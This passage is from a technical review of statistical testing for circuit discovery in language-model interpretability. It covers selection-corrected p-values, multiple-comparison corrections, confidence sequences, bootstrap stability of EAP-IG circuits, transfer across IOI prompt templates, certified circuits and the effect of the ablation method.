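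The other two methods are subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, and head importance score for pruning, which ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their importance. On the induction task, all three methods got much closer to the trained network's output when applied to the trained network than when applied to a reset one. But with zero ablation, these two methods also reduced the divergence in the reset network, and subnetwork probing did so to some extent with resample ablation. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that these two methods are somewhat more likely to find circuits that don't exist.

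The gap between trained and reset networks is weaker evidence than it seems. A circuit that contains every edge of the trained network has a divergence of zero by definition, while the whole reset network is far from the target. Large circuits in the trained network would therefore have lower divergence than large circuits in the reset network even with randomly chosen edges. The results within the reset network are more informative, because any improvement there must come from the search exploiting a network that lacks the behaviour.

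A formal test could take this into account by scoring each network on how much closer the search gets to the trained network's output than random edge sets of the same size do. If the search's advantage is about as large in reset networks as in the trained one, its success is no evidence of a learned mechanism. Conmy and colleagues compared the methods at different circuit sizes but did not calculate p-values. One of their ACDC searches for the IOI circuit took eight minutes on one graphics card, so searching 20 reset networks would take less than three hours. Some of their larger searches took several hours, so the same test would take days for those.

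Their reset networks are also only partly random, because the procedure does not change the word embeddings or the MLPs' weight matrices. This may be an advantage for the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues' claim concerns only the attention heads, so the null should disrupt those heads and change as little else as possible.

A brief literature search found no other study that ran circuit discovery on a randomised language model, though researchers have found circuits in small random networks and have matched random networks to high-level algorithms. Punzo and colleagues use the term "random initialization", but it refers to repeated searches of the same trained model with three random seeds and different prompts, rather than to randomised weights. The circuits shared most of their edges, which shows that the search is stable, but a search can be just as stable on a network that has learned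 nothing.

A partly trained network could be a harder null for circuits to beat than a reset one. Early in training, a model may already predict that a name follows "gave an apple to" without predicting the right name. A circuit found in that network could reproduce some of the final model's output, so the real circuit would have to do better than grammar alone allows. But saved versions from one training run resemble each other, so 20 of them would not count as 20 independent draws. A valid p-value would require training many models from scratch, which is feasible for small Transformers but very expensive for large ones.

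## Correcting for the search, for many comparisons and for repeated looks

The tests described so far assume the candidate circuit was chosen in advance. In practice, a researcher finds it by scoring many subgraphs and keeping one that scores well. A p-value calculated without accounting for this search is misleading, because the best of many arbitrary subgraphs also scores well. Similar errors arise when a researcher tests many components and reports only the significant ones, or keeps adding prompts until the result looks convincing.

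### The best of a hundred random circuits

Suppose a researcher draws 100 random circuits, keeps the most faithful one, and puts it through Shi and colleagues' sufficiency test against 100 new random circuits. It needs 96 wins to pass, so it fails only if at least five new circuits beat it. That happens only if the five best of all 200 circuits are new ones, and the probability of this is

(100/200) · (99/199) · (98/198) · (97/197) · (96/196) ≈ 0.03

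The chosen circuit therefore passes about 97% of the time, even though the search drew circuits at random. A single random circuit would pass about 5% of the time.

The chosen circuit does beat about 99% of random circuits on average, as the test indicates, but it doesn't follow that the researcher has found the mechanism.

Selection also inflates the chosen circuit's score, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose 100 circuits all recover 60% of the model's logit difference, but the researcher measures each on so few prompts that the scores have a standard error of 3 percentage points. The highest of the 100 scores will be about 67.5% on average, and the extra 7.5 points are measurement error.

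Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for choosing the best-scoring candidate. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated 2,000 datasets in which an analyst picks the candidate with the highest measured value and calculates a 90% confidence interval for its true value. When the candidates had no real effects, the interval contained the true value less than 1% of the time. This rose to 78% with medium effects and 89% with strong effects. The error is largest when there are no real effects because chance alone then determines which candidate has the highest measured value.

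### Testing on fresh prompts

The simplest remedy for an inflated score is to choose the circuit on one set of prompts and test it on another. In the example above, the winner would score about 60% on the new prompts, like all the others. Neufeld and colleagues also describe a method that uses all the data for both steps, by working out how the test statistic is distributed given that this candidate won. That distribution would be very hard to derive for a circuit search, because a search such as ACDC makes thousands of decisions that depend on one another. Splitting the prompts is more practical, since they are usually easy to obtain.

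Splitting helps only if the two sets really differ. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) looked for attention heads that respond to how many times a symbol occurs, using a design they call controlled evidence aggregation. Each prompt contains 200 letters, some B and some C, followed by 50 As and a request to choose between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. The count effect is the change in the logit difference between the two words when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150.

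Li and colleagues ran the search in Pythia-410M, which has 384 attention heads, for four orderings of the letters: Bs first, Cs first, alternating, and random. For each count, they selected heads on 48 prompts and evaluated them on a separate batch of 96. However, three of the orderings allow only one prompt per count, so the evaluation batch repeated the prompt they had used for selection. They acknowledge this and give no sampling intervals for those three orderings.

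A stronger check is to test the chosen heads on a different task. Li and colleagues wrote prompts with sixteen reports about an item, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and asked the model whether more reports supported one state than the other. The two state words appear equally often whichever state most reports support, so the model can't answer by counting words. Its accuracy was 77.2% with all heads intact. The table shows its accuracy after they removed eight heads.

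| Heads removed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Chosen on prompts with reports | 15.2 |
| Chosen on prompts with symbols | 8.2 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.8 |

The search that produced the second set used no reports, so luck in the selection prompts can't explain the gap between 8.2 and 0.8. A later version of the experiment found falls of 7.4 points in Pythia-410M, 8.6 in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2. But the original comparison lacks the confidence intervals that the study's own criterion required, and the later averages have none either. The 0.8 is also an average over many random sets, so it doesn't show how often a single random set does as much damage as the chosen one. Li and colleagues chose the second set using symbol prompts that asked for "yes" or "no" instead of "various" or "successful". The questions about the reports have the same two answers,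 so the heads may help the model produce those words rather than weigh the evidence.

Testing on fresh prompts doesn't correct for choosing the best of many random circuits. The chosen circuit is better than a typical random circuit on any set of prompts, because the search exploited real differences between parts of the network. Prompts also stop being fresh once a researcher sees the result, adjusts the circuit and tests it on them again.

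### Repeating the whole search

A researcher can account for the search by repeating it where there is no effect to find and comparing the results. One way is to search randomised networks, which lack the mechanism. Another is to use a selection-matched null, where the researcher keeps the model intact, removes the effect from the data and repeats the whole search.

Li and colleagues built such a null for the random ordering. Their search ranks all 384 heads by how much each head's direct contribution to the logit difference changes with the count, and keeps the top 192. It then tests these one at a time, keeps the best 48, and builds a set by adding one head after another, up to 12. A set's score combines how much of the count effect disappears when the heads' outputs are set to zero with how closely the effect returns when averages from the other count replace those outputs. In the main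 experiment with the random ordering, the search chose about seven heads, and zeroing them removed 87% of the effect, compared with 7% for random heads from the same layers.

The null relies on matched pairs of prompts. Each pair has one prompt with 50 Bs and one with 150, and every position that holds a B in the first also holds one in the second. If the number of Bs made no difference to the model, the labels "low" and "high" would be interchangeable within each pair. The procedure is as follows:

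1. Swap the two labels in each pair with probability 1/2. The prompts for selection, for evaluation and for supplying replacement values each get their own swaps.
2. Rerun every stage of the search with the new labels and the same limits.
3. Score the resulting heads on the evaluation prompts, again with the new labels.
4. Do this 99 times and count the reruns that score at least as high as the real search.

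The real search scored 2.69 logits, with a 95% interval from 2.55 to 2.80, and none of the 99 reruns reached that score. The p-value is therefore (1 + 0)/(99 + 1) = 0.01, the lowest that 99 reruns can give. The reruns give a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 3.7% for the true probability that a rerun reaches the real search's score. Li and colleagues could not test the other three orderings because the procedure needs at least eight different pairs and each of those orderings has only one.

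They measured the score in logits, not as a share of the count effect, because swapping the labels leaves almost no count effect to divide by. Circuits in random networks raise the same difficulty. But a score in logits makes this null very easy to reject, because the score can never exceed the count effect in the data used to calculate it. With the real labels, that effect was about 3.2 logits in the main experiment. With random labels, the pairs' effects mostly cancel, typically leaving around 0.3 logits over 96 pairs. Whichever heads a rerun selects, it could reach 2.69 only if roughly nine in ten pairs were swapped or roughly nine in ten were left alone, which essentially never happens. The rejection therefore shows mainly that the number of Bs affects the model, and is little evidence that the search chose the right heads.

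An alternative is to rerun the search with swapped labels, then score the selected heads with the real labels. Li and colleagues do this as a diagnostic but do not base the p-value on it. One weakness is that a rerun could select the same heads as the real search if the count effect is similar in every pair. Swapping labels would then shrink every head's apparent contribution by about the same factor, so their ranking would hardly change.

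Li and colleagues say that rejecting the null doesn't establish that the set of heads is minimal, that the mechanism is unique, or that the model's response to the symbols is correct in any sense. They also treat the effect of a small set of heads, the rejection of the null, and the transfer to another task as three separate claims.

A more direct way to address the problem of the best random circuit would be to compare the search's result with the best of an equal number of random sets. This search scores 192 single heads and then at most 510 sets, for a maximum of 702 candidates. A researcher could draw 702 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the set the search found, keep the one that scores best on the selection prompts, and score it on the evaluation prompts. Repeating this 99 times would give a reference distribution without changing any labels. Wu and Barez did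 something similar on a smaller scale, keeping the best of ten tries for their random circuits. If the heads from the real search still scored higher, the number of tries alone could not explain their success.

### Bonferroni and false discovery rates

Researchers also test heads or edges one by one and report those with significant effects. Some will pass by chance, as voxels did in the dead salmon's brain. The Bonferroni correction, which Shi and colleagues use in their minimality test, caps the probability of any false finding. False discovery rate control is less strict and caps the expected share of findings that are false.

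The usual method for this is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The researcher sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 · k/m, and accepts the results with the k lowest p-values as findings. The table shows the six lowest of ten invented p-values.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
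| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.005 | 0.030 |

Two heads pass under Bonferroni and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a particular sense, and tests of heads that read from and write to the same residual stream may not be. A version that allows any dependence divides the limits for m tests by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 5.6 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

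The right correction depends on the claim. If a researcher claims that every head in a list matters, one false finding makes the claim wrong, so Bonferroni is appropriate. Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% is enough for a shortlist that the researcher will test again. The 5% applies to the shortlist as a whole, and its weakest heads are usually more likely to be false findings than its strongest.

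Even with a Bonferroni correction, the winner's interval can be unreliable when the wrong candidate wins. In another simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, one candidate had a true value of 4 and all the others had a true value of 0, with a measurement error of 1. Bonferroni intervals with a nominal coverage of 90% contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate won. Fresh data avoids this problem because the new measurement doesn't depend on which candidate won.

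### Choices that researchers do not count

A correction must also cover the tests a researcher could have reported after making different choices. Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, calculated how much this matters in a study of 192 attention heads from six layers of Gemma 4 31B, a Google language model. Bektursun measured how strongly each head attends, in 95 English sentences, to words that match the current word, and how much removing the head harms performance on four non-language tasks, such as copying a string of bits.

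Four heads that ranked first or second for harm on at least one task were also among the top 38 for word matching. If the two rankings were unrelated, the probability of this would be

(38 · 37 · 36 · 35)/(192 · 191 · 190 · 189) ≈ 0.0013

The cut-off of 38 came from requiring a head to score at least 1.5 times the average, a rule that Bektursun describes as fixed in advance. The result is sensitive to this choice. With a cut-off of 30, only three of the four heads qualify and the p-value is 0.012, but with a cut-off of 31, all four qualify and the p-value falls to 0.0006.

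Bektursun therefore shuffled the attention scores among the heads 10,000 times and, for each shuffle, used whichever option gave the best match. The options were three cut-offs and three attention patterns: attending to matching words, to the word after an earlier occurrence of the current one, or to the previous word.

| Choices counted | p-value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0013 |
| Attention pattern | 0.0013 |
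| Cut-off | 0.0037 |
| Both | 0.0133 |

Counting both choices raises the p-value tenfold. The second figure looks too low, because three chances to find a match should roughly triple the probability, as they do between the third and fourth rows.

The calculation also leaves out a fifth head, which ranked second for harm on one of the tasks but only 114th for word matching. Bektursun reports that four matches out of five give a p-value of 0.006, without correcting for the other choices. With a cut-off of 50, the loosest of the three, the p-value would be about 0.017, and allowing for three attention patterns could raise it to about 0.05. The same data that gave the original 0.0013 would then be borderline evidence.

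Even a convincing p-value here would show only that two rankings overlap. When Bektursun kept the four named heads and removed the other 188, performance on all four tasks fell to chance.

### Looking at the results before the end

Researchers often check results as the data arrive and stop once the results look good enough, which raises the probability of a false finding. If a researcher tests a true null hypothesis at the 0.05 level after every tenth of the data, the probability of at least one rejection is about 19%. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals have the same problem, because their coverage is guaranteed only for one look at a sample size fixed in advance.

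Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts methods from sequential statistics to experiments that intervene on a network. The researcher begins by stating the estimand, the exact quantity to estimate:

θ = E[ Y(X, I) ], with X drawn from 𝒟 and I drawn from Π

X is an input, I is an intervention, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. The distributions 𝒟 and Π specify which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and the choice of distributions can change the result substantially. In one experiment, Asiaee compressed a hidden layer of a digit classifier from 512 units to 256. The compressed network agreed with the original in 99% of tests that replaced about a tenth of the remaining units' values with values from another image, but in only 69% of tests that replaced about half.

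For circuits, the score is the share of the behaviour that returns when the experimenter runs the model on a corrupted prompt but gives the chosen heads their outputs from the original prompt:

Y = (patched − corrupted)/(original − corrupted)

The method needs bounded scores, so values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. A circuit that overshoots the model therefore scores 1, which it would not under Shi and colleagues' measure of faithfulness.

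For one planned look after n independent runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that contains θ with probability at least 1 − δ:

average score ± √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With δ = 0.05, an interval of ±0.05 takes 738 runs. The same formula applies when the researcher searches and tests on the same prompts, but δ is replaced with δ/K to cover K circuits at once. The number of runs therefore grows only with the logarithm of K. GPT-2 small has about 10¹⁸ possible sets of 13 heads, yet about 9,040 runs are enough for an interval of ±0.05 that holds for all of them together, including whichever set the search selects. With fresh prompts, the final test needs only 738 runs.

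A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that are all correct together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the researcher can look after every run and stop at any time. The simple version that Asiaee describes gives each look its own share of the permitted error:

δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), half-width = √( ln(2/δₙ) / (2n) )

The shares shrink as n grows and add up to δ. The table compares the widths for δ = 0.05. For ten planned looks, each look gets δ/10, and the table gives the width at the last look.

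| Looks | Half-width after 738 runs | Runs needed for ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One, planned | 0.050 | 738 |
| Ten, planned | 0.064 | 1,199 |
| Any number | 0.109 | about 4,170 |

With this method, a researcher who settles for ten looks at the results needs less than a third as many runs as one who looks without limit.

### Intervals based on betting

The simple bound is wide because it allows for scores that vary as much as possible between 0 and 1. Asiaee also uses a version that takes advantage of scores that vary little. For every possible average m, imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the true average is not m. After each score Yₜ, the capital is multiplied by

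1 + λₜ(Yₜ − m)

where λₜ is the size and direction of the bet, chosen from earlier scores only. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the researcher can therefore rule out any m whose gambler reaches a capital of 20.

Suppose every score is exactly 1 and m is 0.9. At the largest permitted bet, 0.5, each run multiplies the capital by 1.05, so the capital passes 20 after 62 runs. Asiaee found a similar number when comparing an uncompressed network with itself, so that every test agreed. The betting method took 64 runs to show that agreement was at least 0.90, while the simple bound took 889.

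### Searching for failures

A researcher who finds a failure may want to run more tests like it, but the plain average would then overstate how common failures are. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting the scores. A proportion 1 − α of the tests still comes from the original distribution Π, and the rest can come from any distribution the researcher chooses based on earlier results. Each score is weighted by the intervention's probability under Π divided by its probability under the mixture of the two distributions, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α).

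For example, suppose one kind of intervention makes up 10% of Π and fails half the time, while the others never fail. The true failure rate is 5%. If α is 0.3 and all the extra tests go to the risky kind, that kind makes up 37% of the sample, and the unweighted failure rate is 18.5%. Weighting each risky test by 0.10/0.37, or about 0.27, brings the estimate back to 5%.

The weights keep the estimate unbiased, but they don't necessarily reduce the number of runs needed. Asiaee compared ordinary sampling with a method that updates its choice of tests after every 100 results. To show that a poor compressed network fell below 70% agreement, ordinary sampling took a median of 88 runs and the updating method took 118. To show that a good one reached 90%, ordinary sampling took 1,217 and the updating method took 3,800. The updating method finished sooner in three of the five matched comparisons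 on the poor network, but five comparisons are little evidence that it finds failures faster.

### Results for the IOI task

Asiaee applied the two kinds of confidence sequence to five sets of heads in GPT-2 small, with a budget of 2,000 runs each. The table shows how many runs it took to establish that the average recovery was at least 0.90 or 0.95. A dash means 2,000 runs were not enough.

| Heads | Average recovery | 0.90, simple bound | 0.90, betting | 0.95, betting |
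|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | – | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | – | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

The simple bound never established 0.95. After 2,000 runs, its half-width was about 0.070, compared with about 0.005 for the betting method, so whether the same data support a strong or a weak claim depends on the method.

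The three-head set's 96% recovery doesn't mean that those heads can do the task alone. They are name movers, the heads near the end of the model that copy the right name to the output. Their outputs on the original prompt contain the results of the earlier heads that determined which name to copy, so patching them into the corrupted run also transfers those results. More runs would narrow the interval but wouldn't remove this problem. Asiaee makes the general point that the method reliably estimates a stated quantity but can't establish that the quantity captures the causal structure of interest.

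### What an interval adds to a verdict

A pass or fail result leaves out both the size of an effect and the precision of the measurement. A circuit that beats the whole model on 5 of 20 inputs passes Shi and colleagues' equivalence test, but the exact 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 9% to 49%. The interval shows that 20 inputs are too few to tell whether the circuit is nearly equivalent to the model or far worse. With 25 wins in 100, the interval runs from about 17% to 35%, entirely below the tolerated range of 40% to 60%.

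With a lot of data, the interval also helps readers avoid mistaking a small shortfall for a large one. The 13-head set recovers between about 96.7% and 97.7% of the behaviour. A test would reject the hypothesis of perfect recovery, but the interval shows that the shortfall is only about 3 percentage points. Readers can also apply their own standard, such as 90% or 95%, without a new test.

Researchers can also use intervals to compare two explanations, provided they score both on the same inputs and interventions and calculate an interval for the difference. Asiaee did this for two compressed digit classifiers whose agreement with the original network differed by 3.3 percentage points. The simple bound gave a margin of ±6.7 points, too wide to determine which was better, but the betting method reduced it to ±1.6 points, which was enough to separate them.

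## How the result changes with the prompts and the ablation method

Changing the sample of prompts, the search method or the ablation rule can produce a different circuit. Confidence bounds on a fixed circuit's score don't show whether a second search would find the same circuit. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat the circuit itself as an estimate, like a survey average, and measure how much it varies.

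### Repeating the search on new samples

Searches such as EAP-IG score every edge on every prompt, average the scores and keep the edges with the highest averages.

Méloux and colleagues calculated exact edge scores in GPT-2 small by replacing the value on one edge at a time. They found that the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), the gradient-based approximation that EAP-IG refines, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts removes much of this noise, so an edge whose standard deviation equals its mean has an average that is accurate to about 10%. But the search then uses these averages to decide whether to include each edge, and if many edges have similar scores, a 10% error can move an edge across the cut-off.

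Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG repeatedly to see how much the circuits varied. They used the IOI task, the greater-than task and subject–verb agreement, in which the model chooses a singular or plural verb. The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one trained to follow instructions. For each combination of task and model, they drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and ran EAP-IG on each. They also ran it on new datasets from the same generator and on paraphrased prompts.

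They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. Two circuits of 10 edges each that share 8 have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. They also recorded the circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's. The table averages the published results for the five combinations of model and task that all three experiments cover.

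| What changed | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample of the prompts | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New dataset from the same generator | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in prompt wording than to sampling noise. The comparison is doubtful, because bootstrapping imitates drawing new data, so bootstrap samples and new datasets should give similar results. In Llama-3.2-1B, the IOI circuits from bootstrap samples disagreed with the model on 66% of inputs, while those from new datasets disagreed on 15%. Sampling noise alone is unlikely to produce such a gap, so the two experiments probably differed in some other way, such as the size of the datasets or circuits.

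Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. Of the eight combinations with published bootstrap results, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets this standard, with every sample giving the same circuit. The other seven averages range from 0.33 to 0.69.

The circuits are still far from arbitrary. In a separate experiment on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied the data, the scoring method, the ablation and the rule for selecting edges together. The resulting 330 circuits used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges between them. About half of those 464 edges appeared in fewer than 10% of the circuits. Only four appeared in more than 80% according to the published list of frequencies, although its caption gives seven. The most frequent edge, from the next-to-last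 MLP to the output, appeared in 92%.

### Repeatable circuits can be wrong

High overlap means that the search gives similar answers on similar data, but those answers can still be wrong. In Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits for subject–verb agreement had an average overlap of 0.80 across new datasets, yet they disagreed with the model on 77% of inputs. A search that returned the same hundred edges whatever the data would have a perfect overlap of 1. More realistically, if a gradient approximation underestimates an important edge on every prompt, every repeated search will leave that edge out.

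Low overlap can also mislead, because the index depends on the circuits' sizes. In the instruction-trained Llama model, Méloux and colleagues found a greater-than circuit with 28 edges when the ablation used averages and one with 16 edges when it used values from a corrupted prompt. Their overlap was 0.571, or 16/28, so the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. A third circuit, with 10 edges, came from a search that took the median of the edge scores instead of their sum. It shares only three edges with the 28-edge circuit, which gives an overlap of 0.086. All three circuits had an error of about 0.2.

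### From one IOI template to another

Bootstrap samples are drawn from the prompts a researcher already has, so they can't show whether a circuit works on other versions of the task. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this by writing variants of four tasks and scoring each variant's circuit on the others. They found each circuit by running EAP-IG on 600 prompts and keeping 5% of the model's edges, then scored it on 200 new prompts. The score is the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers, with an empty circuit as the baseline.

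The table gives some of their results for IOI in GPT-2 small. "Answer first" prompts put the correct name first, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and "answer second" prompts swap the first two names. The variant with letters replaces the names with labels such as "Person X" and "Person Y".

| Circuit found on | Answer first | Answer second | Letters | Three people |
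|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Answer second | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Letters | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Three people | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Swapping the first two names changes the result a lot. On sentences where the answer is the second name, the circuit found on those sentences recovers 0.85, while the circuit found on sentences where the answer comes first recovers 0.52. GPT-2 small gets about 99% of both kinds of sentence right, so the gap isn't due to one order being too hard for the model.

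The scores also depend on how well the search works. On three-person sentences, the circuit found on those sentences scores 0.56, while the circuit found on sentences with the answer second scores 0.68. EAP-IG therefore missed a better circuit of the same size, and a low score on another variant may mean that the search worked badly rather than that the model uses a different mechanism there. As a check, Rai and colleagues ablated every edge directly instead of estimating its effect from gradients. The circuit found with the answer first then recovered 0.87 on its own order but 0.54 on the other, so the failure to transfer does not depend on the gradient approximation.

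Pooling the templates can hide such failures. With direct ablation, a circuit found on both orders together recovered 0.94 on a pooled test set, but this combined 0.95 on sentences with the answer second and only 0.57 on sentences with the answer first. The sentences with the answer first evidently contribute little to the pooled score.

Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants across three models and four tasks. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the target variant's own circuit by more than a noise floor. They set this floor at the 95th percentile of the difference between the two scores, resampling the test prompts in pairs. Circuits transferred both ways in 43 pairs, one way in 86 and neither way in 7. Replacing names with letters made transfer fail in both directions in all three models.

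The noise floor covers the choice of test prompts but not variation in the search. That variation is considerable, since circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's data overlapped by only 0.58. (Two random sets of this size overlap by about 0.03.) A better comparison would repeat the search on new prompts from the same variant and measure how far those circuits fall short of each other. Some of the 86 one-way failures, in which the shortfall is often small, might then disappear.

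A good score on a mixed dataset is also weak evidence of a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed IOI sentences with a task in which GPT-2 small must continue a repeated sequence. A circuit found on the mixture scored 0.63 on each task. But the circuit found on IOI alone scored only 0.24 on sequences, and the one found on sequences alone scored −0.47 on IOI, which is worse than an empty circuit. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 98% belonged to at least one of the two separate circuits.

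To address this, they group the prompts by which edges matter for each one, then search for a circuit within each group. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, this grouping mostly separated the two variants. In the other pairs, the groups' circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups, so the method detects only clear differences between prompts.

### A guarantee against changes to the data

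Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to build stability into the search. Their method works with any search that turns a dataset into a list of selected components, which may be edges or neurons. For edges, it runs as follows:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with probability p, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the search selects each edge.
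3. Keep an edge if a statistical test shows that its true selection rate exceeds a threshold τ, such as 0.9. Exclude it if the rate at which the search rejects it exceeds τ, and otherwise abstain, which also leaves the edge out of the circuit.

The stability guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone replaces r of the prompts. In any one run, all r are deleted with probability pʳ, and the search then works from the same data as before. The replacement can therefore change the result in at most a share 1 − pʳ of the runs. An edge with a selection rate above τ keeps a rate above τ − (1 − pʳ), which is at least one half as long as pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ. The largest r that satisfies this is

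r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The same formula covers added and deleted prompts. For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.95 and τ = 0.9, which gives r = 9. They correct for the number of edges, so all the decisions hold together with 99.9% confidence.

The proof shows that a majority of runs would still select a certified edge after up to r changes, but not that the edge would pass the threshold again. This is weaker than the theorem, which states that the certified decisions stay the same. With the IOI settings, nine replacements could lower an edge's selection rate from 92% to about 55%. Most runs would still select the edge, but the method would abstain and drop it from the certified circuit.

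The largest guarantees also come from very small samples. For the greater-than task, Anani and colleagues report r = 50 with only 100 prompts and a deletion probability of 0.99. Each run then keeps one prompt on average, and 37% of runs keep none. An edge can be selected in more than 90% of runs only if the search also selects it in nearly three quarters of the empty runs, or if the software redraws those runs. Redrawing would lower the guarantee to about 29 replacements.

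Very small samples also favour edges that matter for almost every prompt. If sentences with different name orders use partly different edges, the method may leave out those that only one order uses and find only a common core of the mechanism. This may partly explain why the certified circuits are small. The certified IOI circuit matched the model's accuracy of 100% with 13% of the edges, while the ordinary EAP-IG circuit needed 30%. For greater-than, the figures were 1% and 4%. Anani and colleagues chose the best of nine settings for each task based on the results, which may account for part of the advantage.

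The computing time depends on the search method. If a search scores each example separately and then averages the scores, the researcher can store them and reuse them in every run. In an image model, this reduced the time for 1,000 runs from 1,007 seconds to 2.4 seconds. A single search took 1.0 second. ACDC can't use this shortcut, because each of its decisions depends on earlier ones. At eight minutes per search, 1,000 runs would take more than five days.

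The guarantee covers a limited number of changes to one dataset, so it is of little use for a new template that changes every prompt. It also doesn't show that the circuit is correct, because the method would certify every edge found by a search that ignored the data.

### The ablation method

The score of a circuit can change even if the circuit and the prompts stay the same. Miller and colleagues were apparently the first to study this systematically for whole circuits. They describe an ablation by six choices:

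- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which replacement value to use
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to corrupt a normal run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on its complement

They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

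For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads outside the circuit, which left every connection between the circuit's heads intact, including many that their account does not mention. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated all the edges outside the circuit, its average recovery rose from 87% to nearly 150%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name much more strongly than the full model did. The result also depended on how many sentences were averaged to compute the replacement activations. Averaging over about four sentences reproduced the published 87%, and larger samples gave higher scores. Miller and colleagues suggest that averages over few sentences still favour particular wrong names.

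Another circuit identifies the sport a famous athlete plays. Its accuracy fell to zero when the replacement values came from a single other prompt instead of an average. Values from another athlete's prompt favour that athlete's sport, and averaging over athletes removes this bias.

Even in models whose true circuit is known, which edges count as part of it depends on the ablation method. Conmy and colleagues tested their search on compiled Tracr models and defined the true circuit as the edges needed under zero ablation, but their search used resample ablation. Resampling preserves information that is the same in every input, so the search could discard the edges that carry it. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit by resample ablation and made all three search methods work on edges, each method recovered it perfectly.

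They conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. Under zero ablation, for example, a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) must work out that a name comes next, as well as which name it is.

Later results also show that the ablation method matters. In the settings experiment of Méloux and colleagues, two IOI searches in the instruction-trained Llama model selected the same six edges, but the circuit's error was 69% when the ablation used values from corrupted prompts and 82% when it used averages for each token position. The difference presumably comes from how the ablation affects the scoring. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues also made corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the word embeddings. The selected edges changed with the strength of the noise, and overlap varied most at an intermediate strength of about 0.2.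 The type of ablation also changed the conclusion in two other cases, the reversed knockout result of Shi and colleagues and the in-context learning circuit of Gao and Gao.

### Testing over a declared family

The p-value of a circuit test applies to one distribution of prompts, one score and one ablation rule. The faithfulness in Shi and colleagues' tests is F(M, C; 𝒟, s, a), where 𝒟 is the distribution of prompts, s the score and a the ablation. If a researcher tests a circuit on sentences where the answer appears first, using resample ablation, a claim about "the circuit for IOI" goes far beyond what the researcher tested.

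A researcher who wants to make the broader claim could state in advance which prompts and ablations it covers. For IOI, the claim might cover six kinds of prompt (answer first, answer second, passive, letters, three people, and an extra sentence in the middle) and two ablations (values from one sentence with three different names, and averages over many such sentences), for a total of 12 combinations. Zero ablation would not be included, because it changes the task the circuit has to perform.

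The researcher would keep the circuit fixed, generate new prompts for each combination and run the sufficiency test in each one, scoring the random circuits under the same conditions as the candidate. The null hypothesis is that the circuit is insufficient in at least one combination, and the researcher rejects it only if all 12 tests are significant at the 0.05 level. As with the claim that every edge is needed, no Bonferroni correction is necessary.

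Requiring 12 passes lowers the test's statistical power. A circuit that beats 98% of all random circuits in every combination passes a single test against 100 of them about 95% of the time, but it would pass 12 independent tests only about half the time. With 300 random circuits per test, it would almost always pass all 12.

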